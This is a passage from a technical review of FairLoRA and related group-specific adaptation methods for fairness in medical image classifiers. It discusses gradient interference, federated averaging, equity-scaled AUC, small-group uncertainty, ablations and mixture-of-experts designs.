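For a step on A's data, the error is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. The gradient for u is −0.5 × s_A = −0.25, and the gradient for s_A is −0.5 × u = −0.5. The step raises u to 1.025 and s_A to 0.55, while s_B does not change. B's effective weight still rises from 0.5 to 0.5125, further from its target of 0.2.

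| | Start | After a step on A | Same step with u frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 1 | 1.025 | 1 |
| s_A | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| s_B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A's loss | 0.1250 | 0.0952 | 0.1013 |
| B's loss | 0.0450 | 0.0488 | 0.0450 |

B's loss rises by about 8.5%, even though its own parameter did not change. Freezing u prevents this but slightly slows A's progress. Sharing u can also help B. If B needed 0.8 instead of 0.2, the same step on A would lower B's loss from 0.045 to 0.041.

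The harm is temporary in this example, because both groups can eventually reach their targets by adjusting their own scaling values. A single step on B's data after the step on A lowers B's loss to 0.037. A rare group waits longer for such corrections. After nine consecutive steps on A, B's loss is 0.072, and one step on B lowers it only to 0.051, still above its starting value. B catches up later, once A is near its target and steps on A change u less. In a real adapter, a group may not recover fully, because its few scaling values can't undo every change to U and V.

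Li and colleagues did not report results for a version with U and V frozen during group-specific training, so we can't tell from their accuracy results how much interference the separate scaling values prevent.

### Interference through averaging

Averaging across hospitals also lets groups affect one another. A hospital that treats mostly group A adjusts U and V mostly for A, and the server then passes those changes on to hospitals that treat mostly B. The weight the server gives each hospital therefore influences how much each group shapes the shared matrices.

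A hospital with no patients from group B has no data for training S_B, but the unchanged value it returns can still dilute other hospitals' updates. Suppose s_B starts a round at 0.5, one hospital lowers it to 0.3, and another has no B patients and returns 0.5. A plain average gives 0.4, losing half of the change. Li and colleagues' algorithm includes a separate weight for each combination of hospital and group, which could prevent this if each weight were based on the hospital's number of patients from that group.

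Averaging the matrices separately also introduces errors of its own. Suppose that two hospitals have both found the right effective weight of 0.2 for B, one with u = 2 and s_B = 0.1, and the other with u = 0.5 and s_B = 0.4. The averages are u = 1.25 and s_B = 0.25, whose product is about 0.31. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-FAIR*, describe this mismatch for ordinary LoRA and add a correction term on the server. (Despite the similar name, LoRA-FAIR is not a version of FairLoRA.)

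Averaging the two LoRA matrices separately can cause a large error. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues, 2026) trained one LoRA adapter on each of four X-ray collections from the United States, Vietnam and Spain, then merged them. Averaging the matrices separately gave a mean AUC of 68.4%, no better than the 68.7% of the model without any adapter. Multiplying each adapter's two matrices first and then averaging the products gave 78.1%. The error is probably smaller in FairLoRA, because it averages after every round and all hospitals start the next round from the same values, whereas this comparison merged fully trained adapters only once.

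Product averaging would be awkward for FairLoRA. The server has to split the averaged product back into thin matrices, which Poudel and colleagues do with a singular value decomposition. FairLoRA has a different product, U S_g V, for each group. Splitting each one separately would give every group its own U and V, so to keep these shared, the server would have to find one U and one V that approximate all the products together.

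Poudel and colleagues also found that weighting each collection by its size lowered the mean AUC from 78.1% to 74.3%, which they attribute to the largest collection, CheXpert, dominating the others. CheXpert had about half of the training images, but the adapter trained on it alone was also the weakest of the four, with a mean AUC of 61.8%. The drop may therefore be due more to giving a poor adapter the most weight than to the collection's size.

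If all hospitals keep one of the two LoRA matrices fixed at the same values, averaging the other gives the exact average of their LoRA updates. According to *FedSVD*, however, fixing a matrix makes the model less expressive, and it often adapts less well. *Fair-FedMOE*, a method with group-specific experts, instead filters out conflicting updates when it merges models from different hospitals.

### Normalization and losses that mix patients

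Batch normalization rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread across the current batch, then applies a trainable gain and offset. Li and colleagues make all batch normalization layers trainable in the version of FairLoRA built on ResNet50, an older image network. Every group's examples therefore update the same gains and offsets, as well as U and V.

Batch normalization can also break the isolation of the scaling values themselves. Suppose that a layer only subtracts the batch mean, and a batch contains one patient from A with the value a and one from B with the value u s_B. After subtraction, A's value is

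a − (a + u s_B)/2 = (a − u s_B)/2

A's output now depends on s_B, so the gradient of A's loss with respect to s_B is nonzero. The effect is smaller in a batch of 32, where each patient contributes only 1/32 of the mean, but the gradient is still not zero. This happens whenever batch normalization follows the adapter and uses batch statistics during training, as it ordinarily does. After training, the layer usually switches to running averages, which mostly reflect the largest group.

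The ViT-B version avoids this problem because vision transformers normalize each image separately. For ResNet50, a developer could freeze the normalization layers or give each group its own, although estimates of a small group's mean and spread would be noisy. FedBN, an earlier federated method, keeps batch normalization local to each hospital, but groups within a hospital still share it.

Some losses have the same effect. Poudel and colleagues train with a contrastive loss, which compares every image in a batch with every text prompt. The loss on a prompt for a patient from A therefore depends on how the model represents B's images. If this setup had group-specific scaling values, A's examples would produce gradients for S_B in any mixed batch. Single-group batches would prevent this, as would calculating the loss separately for each patient.

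### The optimizer and rare groups

A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that a parameter stays still. Many optimizers use momentum, which keeps a running total m of past gradients:

m ← μm + gradient

s_B ← s_B − ηm

With the common setting μ = 0.9, a gradient from one B patient keeps moving s_B for many steps, and nine tenths of the movement comes after the first step. By then, A's examples may have changed U and V, so the movement may no longer suit B.

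Weight decay shrinks parameters slightly at every step, even when they have no gradient. If each step removes 0.1% of a value, s_B falls from 0.5 to about 0.45 over a hundred batches without a B patient. B's parameters therefore shrink more between their own updates when other groups fill more of the batches.

A developer can prevent both effects by updating only the parameters of groups present in the batch, but the software may not do this automatically. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, optimizers skip a parameter that has no gradient but still run the update step on one whose gradient is zero. FairLoRA's formula multiplies every S_g by an entry of the group code, so code that followed it literally would give the S_g of absent groups a gradient of zero rather than no gradient. Li and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, but their paper gives no settings for momentum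 or weight decay, so it is unclear whether either affected their results.

Gradient clipping can also let one group affect another's update. It scales down the whole combined gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold, so a few unusual patients from group A can shrink the step for S_B.

Even without these leaks, a rare group's parameters learn slowly in mixed batches. Spanish speakers make up 1.6% of the eye-scan dataset, and Li and colleagues trained in batches of 32. If each batch were a random sample of the whole dataset, about 60% of batches would contain no Spanish speaker. When a batch contains one, averaging the loss over the batch divides that patient's gradient by 32. On average, the Spanish scaling values would learn as if their learning rate were 1.6% of the nominal rate, while about 58 times as many English speakers as Spanish speakers would contribute to training U and V.

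Dividing each group's gradient by the number of its own members in the batch would restore the size of the update, but one patient's gradient is a noisy estimate of the group's gradient. Adam, another common optimizer, partly compensates for small gradients because it divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Another option is to fill each batch with people from one group, as *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does with demographic profiles. This also gives full-sized updates, but all other groups are absent from the batch, so it becomes more important to stop momentum and weight decay for absent groups.

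### Freezing the shared part first

The most direct way to stop the remaining interference is to train the shared parameters first, freeze them, and then train the group-specific ones. With U and V fixed, group B's loss depends only on S_B, which group A's examples can't change. Averaging across hospitals also becomes exact for each group, because the average of U S_g V then equals U times the average S_g times V.

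FairLoRA can't skip the first stage and freeze its starting values, because U starts at zero and the adapter would do nothing. If 90% of the first stage's examples come from A, the shared patterns will mostly be those useful for A, and freezing makes this bias permanent. For example, suppose the only shared pattern responds to feature x1, but the disease shows up in B through feature x2. The correction for B is then u × s_B × x1, so no value of s_B can make the model respond to x2.

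A developer could use a balanced sample in the first stage, raise the rank to make room for more patterns, or give each group more parameters than a list of scaling values. Cao and colleagues choose the last option for survey answers. They first train a shared adapter on randomly assigned answers so that it learns the answer format, then freeze it and train demographic adapters.

### Orthogonality penalties

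An orthogonality penalty encourages two adapters to use different directions. In LoRA's notation, the rows of A are the patterns that an adapter detects in its input. If A_shared and A_group are the A matrices of a shared and a group-specific adapter, a simple penalty is

‖A_shared A_groupᵀ‖²

which adds up the squared dot products between every row of one matrix and every row of the other. It is zero only if all the shared patterns are perpendicular to all the group-specific ones. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.36, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no penalty. There is usually plenty of room for this, since a layer with 768 inputs can hold 64 mutually perpendicular adapters of rank 12.

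The orthogonality penalty helps keep a group-specific adapter from relearning what the shared adapter already covers, but it doesn't separate the groups' gradients. If both adapters train on mixed data, group A's examples still update the shared adapter, which group B also uses. The two adapters can also learn the same information through orthogonal patterns if the input features are correlated. For example, if two features always have equal values, one adapter could use the first and the other the second, duplicating each other completely without any penalty.

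Cao and colleagues apply a scaled version of this penalty after freezing the shared adapter. Removing the penalty raised the error in their predicted answer distributions by 55 to 79% on three measures. Freezing had already stopped later examples from changing the shared adapter, so the penalty's benefit must have come from something else, such as less duplication. The penalty compares each demographic adapter only with the shared one, so it doesn't directly keep different groups' adapters apart.

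*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell et al., 2025) uses orthogonality for nearly the opposite purpose, to make a model ignore group membership. The method trains one adapter to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex, then penalizes the task adapter for overlapping with it. Different organizations can train the two adapters, so the developer never has to see anyone's sensitive attributes. On two collections of face photographs, the method consistently reduced bias and kept or improved overall performance.

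But it isn't clear that orthogonality caused the improvement. The published penalty is ‖A_taskᵀ A_sensitive − I‖², where I is the identity matrix, plus an equivalent term for B. It is smallest when corresponding columns of the two matrices have a dot product of 1, so it encourages them to overlap. If the code used this formula, training did not push the adapters towards orthogonality, though if the formula is a misprint, the experiment may have tested orthogonality as Kamalaruban and colleagues intended.

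### Projecting away conflicting gradients

Gradient projection leaves all parameters shared but edits the updates. The best-known version is PCGrad, the method from *Gradient Surgery*. If the gradients g_A and g_B have a negative dot product, PCGrad replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

and does the same for g_B with the roles reversed, using the original g_A. Each edited gradient is perpendicular to the other group's original one, so a small step along it no longer raises that group's loss.

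Suppose g_A = (4, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1), so their dot product is −4. Projection turns g_A into (2, 2) and g_B into (0, 1). The table shows how a small step would change each group's loss, in multiples of the step size. It also includes the min-norm method that Bui and colleagues use in GRAIN, which takes the shortest possible weighted average of the gradients.

| Method | Combined gradient | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
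| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | −6 | +1 |
| PCGrad, averaged | (1, 1.5) | −4 | −0.5 |
| Min-norm | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.62 | −0.62 |

The plain average harms B, and both alternatives prevent this but improve A less. With min-norm, a sufficiently small step raises no group's loss, however many groups there are. But the min-norm update stays close to the shorter gradient, so in this example A improves only about a tenth as fast as with the plain average. If one group's gradient reaches zero, the shortest average is also zero, and training stops for every group.

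In FairLoRA, projection should apply only to U and V. In the earlier example with one shared number, A's gradient for u is −0.25 and B's is 0.15. These point in opposite directions, so projection removes both, which has the same effect as freezing u. If a developer instead projected the full list of gradients for u, s_A and s_B, A's edited gradient would contain an entry of 0.1 for s_B. That entry happens to move s_B in the right direction, but A's examples would then help update B's own parameter.

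*Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts PCGrad to LoRA by projecting the gradients for the two LoRA matrices, A and B, separately. Yang and colleagues reason that two tasks may need the same input patterns but use them differently, or the reverse. Their method, Ortho-LoRA, averaged 89.6 across three language tasks, compared with 88.4 for an ordinary shared adapter and 89.9 for a separate adapter per task. It therefore recovered 80% of the performance lost by sharing, though the abstract gives 95%. The gain over ordinary sharing shrank from 1.3 points at rank 4 to 0.7 at rank 32, which fits the idea that tasks conflict more when the adapter has less capacity. Yang and colleagues did not compare Ortho-LoRA with ordinary PCGrad, so their results don't show whether separate projection is better.

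PCGrad had mixed results in a later comparison. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with LoRA on two question-answering datasets, using ten random seeds for each combination. PCGrad had a higher mean accuracy than plain LoRA in six of the eight combinations. The mean rose from 46.1% to 69.9% in one of these, where some plain LoRA runs had failed completely, but fell from 72.6% to 66.4% in one of the other two. GRAIN outperformed plain LoRA in all eight combinations.

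These tests used tasks or random subsets of a batch rather than demographic groups. Projection needs a separate gradient for each group at every step, which made training 1.4 times as long for Ortho-LoRA's three tasks. A rare demographic group's gradient may come from a single patient. If it points against the majority's gradient by chance, PCGrad removes part of a useful update, and min-norm may shrink the update for everyone.

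## Did FairLoRA narrow the accuracy gaps in medical images?

FairLoRA greatly narrowed the accuracy gap between race groups on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and narrowed it slightly on 3D eye scans. On eye photographs, the gap grew. Most groups' scores improved in all three cases, but much of the improvement may come from ordinary LoRA rather than from the group-specific values.

### The patients and the competing methods

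Li and colleagues built the eye dataset from 16,681 patients treated at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear hospital between 2010 and 2022. Each patient had a photograph of the back of the eye and an OCT scan, a 3D image made of 128 slices. The models used eight of those slices. The task was to detect glaucoma, which 49% of the patients had. The labels came from a visual field test, so they are less prone to the reporting errors that affect X-ray labels.

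The team divided these patients at random into three "sites" of similar size, called C1, C2 and C3, and gave each a slightly different demographic mix. The sites therefore don't differ in equipment or medical practice as real hospitals do. The team used 70% of each site's patients for training, 10% for validation and 20%, or about 1,100 patients, for testing.

The chest dataset is closer to a real collaboration between hospitals. It has 10,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and 10,000 from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston one, with each collection acting as a site. Li and colleagues sampled both so that 40.5% of the X-rays showed disease. (The percentages they give for training, validation and testing add up to 110, so the size of the test sets is uncertain.)

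Li and colleagues compared FairLoRA with five other methods for training across sites. FedAvg and FedHEAL update the whole model. PromptFL and FedOTP freeze CLIP and learn only the text prompts that CLIP compares with each image. ViTAdapter adds small trainable layers to the image part of the model. FedHEAL is designed to cope with differences between sites, but none of the five has parameters for demographic groups. They ran most comparisons on two backbones, ViT-B and ResNet50, and the results below are for ViT-B.

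PromptFL and FedOTP are weak comparisons for a test of group-specific parameters. CLIP learned mostly from everyday pictures, and these two methods can't adjust how it processes a medical image. Any adapter in CLIP's image encoder has an advantage over them, whether or not it has group-specific parameters.

### Results by race

The table compares FairLoRA with PromptFL in five tests. The group columns give AUCs, and EOD here is the equal opportunity difference. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

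| Test | Method | Asian | Black | White | Accuracy gap | ES-AUC | EOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye photographs, C2 | PromptFL | 76.3 | 70.1 | 73.1 | 6.2 | 68.0 | 15.0 |
| | FairLoRA | 80.5 | 72.7 | 81.2 | 8.5 | 73.0 | 19.8 |
| Eye photographs, C3 | PromptFL | 72.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 2.5 | 71.3 | 9.7 |
| | FairLoRA | 81.9 | 71.0 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 70.9 | 28.0 |
| OCT scans, C2 | PromptFL | 86.5 | 73.0 | 78.3 | 13.5 | 68.9 | 15.1 |
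| | FairLoRA | 91.3 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 13.0 | 72.9 | 17.2 |
| OCT scans, C3 | PromptFL | 84.2 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 10.8 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| | FairLoRA | 88.3 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 9.5 | 76.1 | 16.2 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC | PromptFL | 78.4 | 70.9 | 81.7 | 10.8 | 70.8 | 21.1 |
| | FairLoRA | 83.9 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 3.3 | 81.2 | 6.4 |

The MIMIC result is encouraging for group-specific parameters. Every group improved, and Black patients, who had been the worst served, improved most, by 11.4 points. The gap in true positive rates fell by more than two thirds. ViTAdapter, which can also adjust the image part of the model, had an AUC of only 69.3% for Black patients and a gap of 14.0 points, so adapting that part doesn't by itself explain the result.

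On the OCT scans, every group gained about four or five points and the gap barely changed. Another method, FedHEAL, had a much smaller gap at C2, with group AUCs from 72.2% to 75.3%, but all three groups had higher AUCs with FairLoRA.

On the photographs, AUC improved far more for Asian and White patients than for Black patients. At C3, FairLoRA's AUC for Black patients was 2.2 points lower than PromptFL's and 3.3 points lower than FedOTP's.

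AUC for Black patients was higher with the methods that train the whole model. With FedHEAL, for example, it was 79.6% at C2 and 76.3% at C3, compared with 72.7% and 71.0% with FairLoRA. FedHEAL's worst-served group was White patients, at 71.5% at C2 and 68.2% at C3. The worst-served group therefore depends on the training method, and a hospital that chose FairLoRA for its higher overall AUC could get a worse model for its Black patients.

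Li and colleagues read their results more favourably, concluding that FairLoRA improves both accuracy and fairness. For race on the photographs, they report that it beat the next-best method by 3.1 points of overall AUC and 2.5 points of ES-AUC. They acknowledge that its equal opportunity and statistical parity differences are "slightly higher" than those of the prompt-based methods, but consider ES-AUC more reliable for three groups. They also argue that the chest test, which uses two real institutions, shows FairLoRA's benefit better than the tests on simulated sites do.

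"Slightly" is accurate for the OCT scans but not for the photographs at C3, where FairLoRA's equal opportunity difference was almost three times PromptFL's. Separate thresholds for each group might reduce that difference. Some of the baselines' error-rate figures may be misprints, because FedHEAL's differences by race on the photographs (21.4 and 22.8 points for equal opportunity, 19.6 and 17.3 for statistical parity) are identical to FedAvg's differences by language on the OCT scans.

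### How ES-AUC can hide a wider gap

Two methods can have almost the same ES-AUC when one has twice the accuracy gap of the other. FedOTP and FairLoRA are an example, on the eye photographs at C3:

| | FedOTP | FairLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall AUC | 75.3 | 78.7 |
| Asian | 70.5 | 81.9 |
| Black | 74.3 | 71.0 |
| White | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| Sum of distances from overall AUC | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| ES-AUC | 70.8 | 70.9 |
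| Accuracy gap | 5.3 | 10.9 |
| Worst-group performance | 70.5 | 71.0 |

FairLoRA's overall AUC is 4.5% higher than FedOTP's in relative terms, but ES-AUC barely changes because its divisor, which grows as group AUCs move away from the overall AUC, is also 4.4% higher (1.110 instead of 1.063). The higher overall AUC comes mostly from better results for White patients, who make up 77% of the dataset. The wider gaps don't show up in worst-group performance either, which rises by half a point because the worst-served group changes from Asian patients under FedOTP to Black patients under FairLoRA.

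Other versions of the formula would favour FairLoRA, even though its gap is wider. The averaged version from *Fair Distillation*, for example, would give 75.9 for FairLoRA and 73.8 for FedOTP.

ES-AUC can also fall when every group improves. On the photographs at C2, grouped by preferred language, FairLoRA had a higher AUC than PromptFL for English speakers (77.8% vs. 74.5%), Spanish speakers (87.1% vs. 77.2%) and speakers of other languages (84.8% vs. 81.6%). Its ES-AUC was still lower (68.0 vs. 68.6) because the AUC for Spanish speakers was 8.6 points above the overall AUC, compared with 2.2 points under PromptFL.

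A poor model can look good if judged only by its accuracy gap, which is why *FairLLaVA* adopts equity-scaled scores. But a single score fixes how much overall performance counts relative to evenness, and readers may disagree with that weighting. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) instead checks the change in AUC and the change in the gap separately, and requires both to be acceptable. By this test, FairLoRA would pass on MIMIC and fail at C3. *Fair-FedMOE* proposes RES-AUC, a score based on the worst-served group that is meant to remain stable as the number of groups grows. Publishing every group's AUC is simpler than any of these, and Li and colleagues do this for their main comparisons.

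Averaging over sites can hide gaps too. On the OCT scans, FairLoRA's average AUCs over the three sites were 84.4% for Asian patients, 78.9% for Black patients and 83.2% for White patients, a gap of 5.5 points between the highest and lowest. The gap was 13.0 points at C2 and 9.5 at C3. Asian patients had the highest AUC at both of those sites, but the averages imply that they had the lowest at C1, about 74%, which largely offset their high scores elsewhere.

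### Gender, age, ethnicity and language

FairLoRA's gains were more even for gender. On the photographs, it scored between five and seven points higher than FedOTP for both men and women at C2 and C3. The gap between men and women stayed at about 2.3 points at C2 but grew from 6.9 to 8.2 at C3. On the MIMIC X-rays, the gap was 4.1 points with PromptFL, 1.3 with FairLoRA and 0.6 with ViTAdapter.

Age is a useful test because Lotfinia and colleagues found that it affects how well X-ray classifiers rank patients, which changing the threshold can't fix. On MIMIC, FairLoRA's AUC was 86.3% for patients under 60 and 81.6% for older ones, compared with 80.8% and 75.4% for PromptFL. Both age groups gained about six points, and the gap fell only from 5.4 points to 4.7. ViTAdapter had a smaller gap of 3.2 points but lower scores for both groups.

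On the photographs, the AUC for Hispanic patients at C2 rose from 67.8% with FedOTP to 75.3% with FairLoRA. At C3, where Hispanic patients already had the higher AUC, the gap between them and non-Hispanic patients fell from 14.9 to 6.1 points, mainly because the AUC for non-Hispanic patients rose. But chance seems to have a strong influence on these scores. Hispanic patients make up just 3.7% of the dataset, or about 40 test patients per site, and their AUC with FedOTP was almost 20 points higher at C3 than at C2, even though both sites' data are random samples from one hospital.

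### How much could be chance?

Li and colleagues report a ± figure with each score but do not explain it. It is probably the spread between repeated training runs. If so, it includes the randomness of training but not the chance variation in which patients ended up in the test set, which matters much more for a small group.

If each site had the same racial mix as the whole dataset, its test set would contain about 93 Asian, 163 Black and 855 White patients. For an AUC of 77%, with half of each group ill, a standard formula for sampling error gives a rough 95% margin of ±10 points for Asian patients, ±7 for Black patients and ±3 for White patients. The printed ± for Black patients with FairLoRA at C3 is 0.7 points.

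Random error also makes the accuracy gap look larger than it is. The gap is the highest group score minus the lowest, so errors in either direction tend to widen it. With the margins above, a model that was equally accurate for all three groups would still have a measured gap of about six points on average. FedOTP's 5.3-point gap at C3 is therefore consistent with no real gap. FairLoRA's 10.9-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, though chance could still explain it.

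The same caution applies to the fall of 3.3 points for Black patients. Both models were tested on the same people, so the difference between them is less noisy than either score, but a fall of this size could still easily be due to chance. The gain of 11.4 points for Black patients on MIMIC is more convincing, though its margin of error depends on how many Black patients were in that test set.

The scores for the smallest groups carry very little information. On the OCT scans at C3, PromptFL, FedOTP and FairLoRA all had the same AUC for Spanish speakers, 87.5% with a ± of zero. On the photographs, PromptFL and FedOTP both had 83.3%. These scores match 21/24 and 20/24, as one would expect if the test set contained only 24 possible pairs of an ill and a healthy Spanish speaker, for example from four ill people and six healthy ones. Reversing the ranking of one pair would then change the AUC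 by about four points.

Large variation is normal with this kind of data. In *FairEnc*, which used a similar collection of eye photographs, the ± for Asian patients' AUC ranged from 2.6 to 11.5 points, depending on which attributes the model was trained to be fair across. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) warns that an audit loses much of its statistical power when groups are very small, so it can miss a real harm to a minority.

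Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new test set at random from the original patients, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) uses 2,000 resamples for its equity-scaled results. For FairLoRA, the most useful version would resample patients within each group and score both models on the same patients, which would give a confidence interval for the change in each group's AUC.

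### What the ablations reveal about the group-specific part

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. The most relevant one compares FairLoRA with other kinds of LoRA on the eye photographs, with patients grouped by race. Adding plain LoRA to PromptFL raised overall AUC by about 3 points and ES-AUC by about 6. Plain LoRA has no group-specific parameters, so these gains come from adapting the image part of CLIP.

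FairLoRA had the highest overall AUC of the variants, at 79.3%. It is less clear how much the group-specific values added to fairness. FairLoRA's ES-AUC was 5.0 points higher than PromptFL's at C2 and 0.4 points lower at C3, while plain LoRA is credited with a gain of about 6 points.

The closest comparison is with SVD-based LoRA, which also uses the product U S V but has one S for all groups. Its overall AUC was strong, but Li and colleagues describe its ES-AUC and group scores as fluctuating between sites. They take this as evidence that separate scaling values keep performance even. But FairLoRA's scores also fluctuated, with an ES-AUC of 73.0 at C2 and 70.9 at C3. Small test groups would produce some fluctuation under any method.

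#### Starting values

Changing only the starting values of the S_g matrices affected overall AUC. When all groups started with the same values, AUC peaked at 79.5% early in training and then dropped to 77.5%. With the mixed scheme, in which half the starting values differ between groups, AUC stayed at about 79%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's inability to distinguish the groups.

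Another possible explanation is that the varied starting values simply make training more stable, and they might do so even if the "groups" were random sets of patients. Groups with identical starting values can still diverge, because each group's values receive their own gradients after the first step. The published comparison gives overall AUC rather than group scores, so we can't tell whether the better starting values helped the worst-served group. The difference is about 1.5 points, half the gain from adding LoRA, so a fair comparison between methods would have to tune each one equally carefully.

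#### Replacing the group code

One ablation switches off the separation after training. Instead of the one-hot code for a patient's race, the model receives each group's share of the dataset, so every patient gets the same mixture of scaling values:

S = 0.084 S_Asian + 0.147 S_Black + 0.769 S_White

On the OCT scans, averaged over sites, this had little effect:

| | With each patient's group | With population shares |
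| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall AUC | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| ES-AUC | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| Asian | 84.4 | 83.7 |
| Black | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| White | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Statistical parity difference | 17.6 | 15.0 |

Li and colleagues present this as good news for clinics that don't know a patient's race, but it is less encouraging for the theory behind the method. The mixture is mostly S_White, so Black patients were diagnosed largely with another group's values, yet their AUC fell by only 0.2 points. Either the model learned very similar values for the groups, or the differences hardly affected how it ranked patients. The 1.7-point drop in ES-AUC suggests that using the correct group's values helps somewhat, but it has no confidence interval.

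The separate values could still have helped during training, for instance by reducing interference in the shared matrices U and V, and this benefit would remain after the code was replaced. Li and colleagues ran this test on the OCT scans, where FairLoRA hardly changed the race gap, so running it on the MIMIC X-rays would be more informative. If Black patients kept their AUC of 82.3% with population shares, using separate scaling values at diagnosis could not be directly responsible for the narrower gap.

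#### Training with more sites

In another ablation, training FairLoRA across the three hospital sites improved overall AUC, ES-AUC and group AUCs by 1 to 3 points on average, compared with training it at each site alone. This supports sharing data across sites, since each has only a third of the patients, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separating groups.

Using all three sites in every round, rather than two chosen at random, raised Hispanic patients' average AUC on the OCT scans from 84.2% to 86.2% and ES-AUC from 77.8 to 79.6. The ± figures were 1.6 to 2.5 points, about as large as the differences.

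### Controls that would settle the question

Unlike its main competitors, FairLoRA adapts the image part of CLIP, has separate values for each group, and receives the patient's group at diagnosis. The controls below would separate the effects of these three differences, and they apply equally to other methods with group-specific parameters.

| Control | What it would test |
| --- | --- |
| Random group labels in the same proportions | Whether demographic groups matter, or any division of patients would do |
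| A shared adapter of equal size, with results for every group | Whether separate parameters improve on ordinary fine-tuning |
| A shared adapter that receives the group as an input | Whether the benefit comes from knowing the group |
| A separate decision threshold for each group | Whether error rates can be equalized without new parameters |
| Confidence intervals for each group's change in AUC | Whether the change could be chance |
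| Choosing the final model on validation patients only | Whether selection has inflated the test scores |

The most direct check would be to shuffle the race codes among patients and train as before, keeping the same number of parameters and the same varied starting values. If the shuffled version did as well for Black patients as the real one, the improvement would have nothing to do with race. If the real version did clearly better, each group's parameters must have learned something useful from that group's examples. Li and colleagues do not report this test.

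SVD-based LoRA at the same rank is almost the same size as FairLoRA, because the group-specific values are such a small share of FairLoRA's adapter. But there is no full table of SVD-based LoRA's AUCs by group and site, for every attribute and for the chest X-rays. This comparison matters most for the MIMIC result, which is the strongest evidence for FairLoRA but was published without a comparison to any form of LoRA.

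Giving a shared adapter each patient's group could improve overall AUC without improving any group's own AUC. Overall AUC compares patients across groups as well as within them. If glaucoma is more common in one group, the model can use this information to raise all of that group's scores by the same amount, which leaves the ranking within each group unchanged.

### Replications

No independent team appears to have published a replication of FairLoRA or a detailed comparison with it. Either would be valuable, given the record of FairCLIP, an earlier method from the same laboratory. FairCLIP fine-tunes CLIP with a penalty that pulls each group's distribution of image-text similarity scores towards the distribution for all patients. Its creators reported that it improved glaucoma detection and fairness.

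Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the experiments on 10,000 eye patients and added a test on face photographs. The penalty brought the groups' score distributions closer together but didn't reliably improve performance or fairness. They found that the original code calculated the penalty differently from the published description and used the test set to select final models. A second version, written to match the description, didn't improve performance or fairness in glaucoma detection either.

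FairLoRA is a different method, so none of this shows that it has the same faults. Li and colleagues have released its code and data, which would let another team run the missing controls.

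## How do expert networks and gated adapters separate groups, and with what results?

Expert networks separate groups by sending their examples through different parts of a model, while gated adapters switch on extra parameters for only some people. Both have usually raised performance for most groups. But when researchers tested the separation on its own, it often added little, and other changes to training did more for the worst-served group.

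### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts replaces one part of a network with several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes. For an input x, the output is

y = g_1(x) E_1(x) + … + g_n(x) E_n(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its weight. The router gives every expert a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two experts, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Many designs keep only the one or two highest weights and set the rest to zero, which saves computation. The router and the experts normally train together, so nobody specifies in advance what each expert is for.

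The weights also control how much groups interfere with each other, much as the scaling values do in FairLoRA. If the experts are otherwise alike, group A's influence on group B through them is roughly proportional to

g_1A g_1B + … + g_nA g_nB

where g_iA is A's weight on expert i. With two experts, the sum is 0.5 if both groups split their weight evenly. It falls to 0.18 if A's weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and B's are the reverse, and rises to 0.82 if both groups put 0.9 on the same expert. So experts reduce interference only when different groups use different ones.

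The simplest way to ensure this is to select the expert by group label. Gradient isolation is then exact for the experts' parameters, but each expert is trained on only one group's data, and the model needs a group label for every new patient. Tan and colleagues' FairSDE has group-specific experts of this general kind, and CuMA uses a demographic router to choose among adapters for cultural values. Alternatively, the router can be trained to choose experts from the input itself. Designs also differ in whether each group has its own experts or has only its own router and shares the experts with all other groups.

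### One expert per group for skin disease

Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*, gave each group its own experts but let the router send some examples across. They argue that methods which hide a patient's skin tone, age or sex from the model discard useful diagnostic information. Basal cell carcinoma, for instance, is about twice as common in men as in women. (Their other example, melanoma, is the wrong way round: it is far more common in White people than in African Americans, not less.)

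They replaced each convolutional layer of an image network with two layers of the same size, one per group, and a small router that picks one of them for each image. To tie experts to groups, training rewards the mutual information between the group C and the chosen expert E:

I(C; E) = Σ P(C, E) log [P(C, E) / (P(C) P(E))]

For two groups of equal size, this is zero if the router splits each group evenly between the experts, 0.19 if it sends 80% of each group to that group's own expert, and 0.69 if it sends all of each group to that expert.

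Complete separation would leave the smaller group's expert with little data. The router therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on its confidence s_k(x) that the image belongs to group k and on the group's size N_k:

P(expert k | x) = (s_k(x) / N_k) / Σ_j (s_j(x) / N_j)

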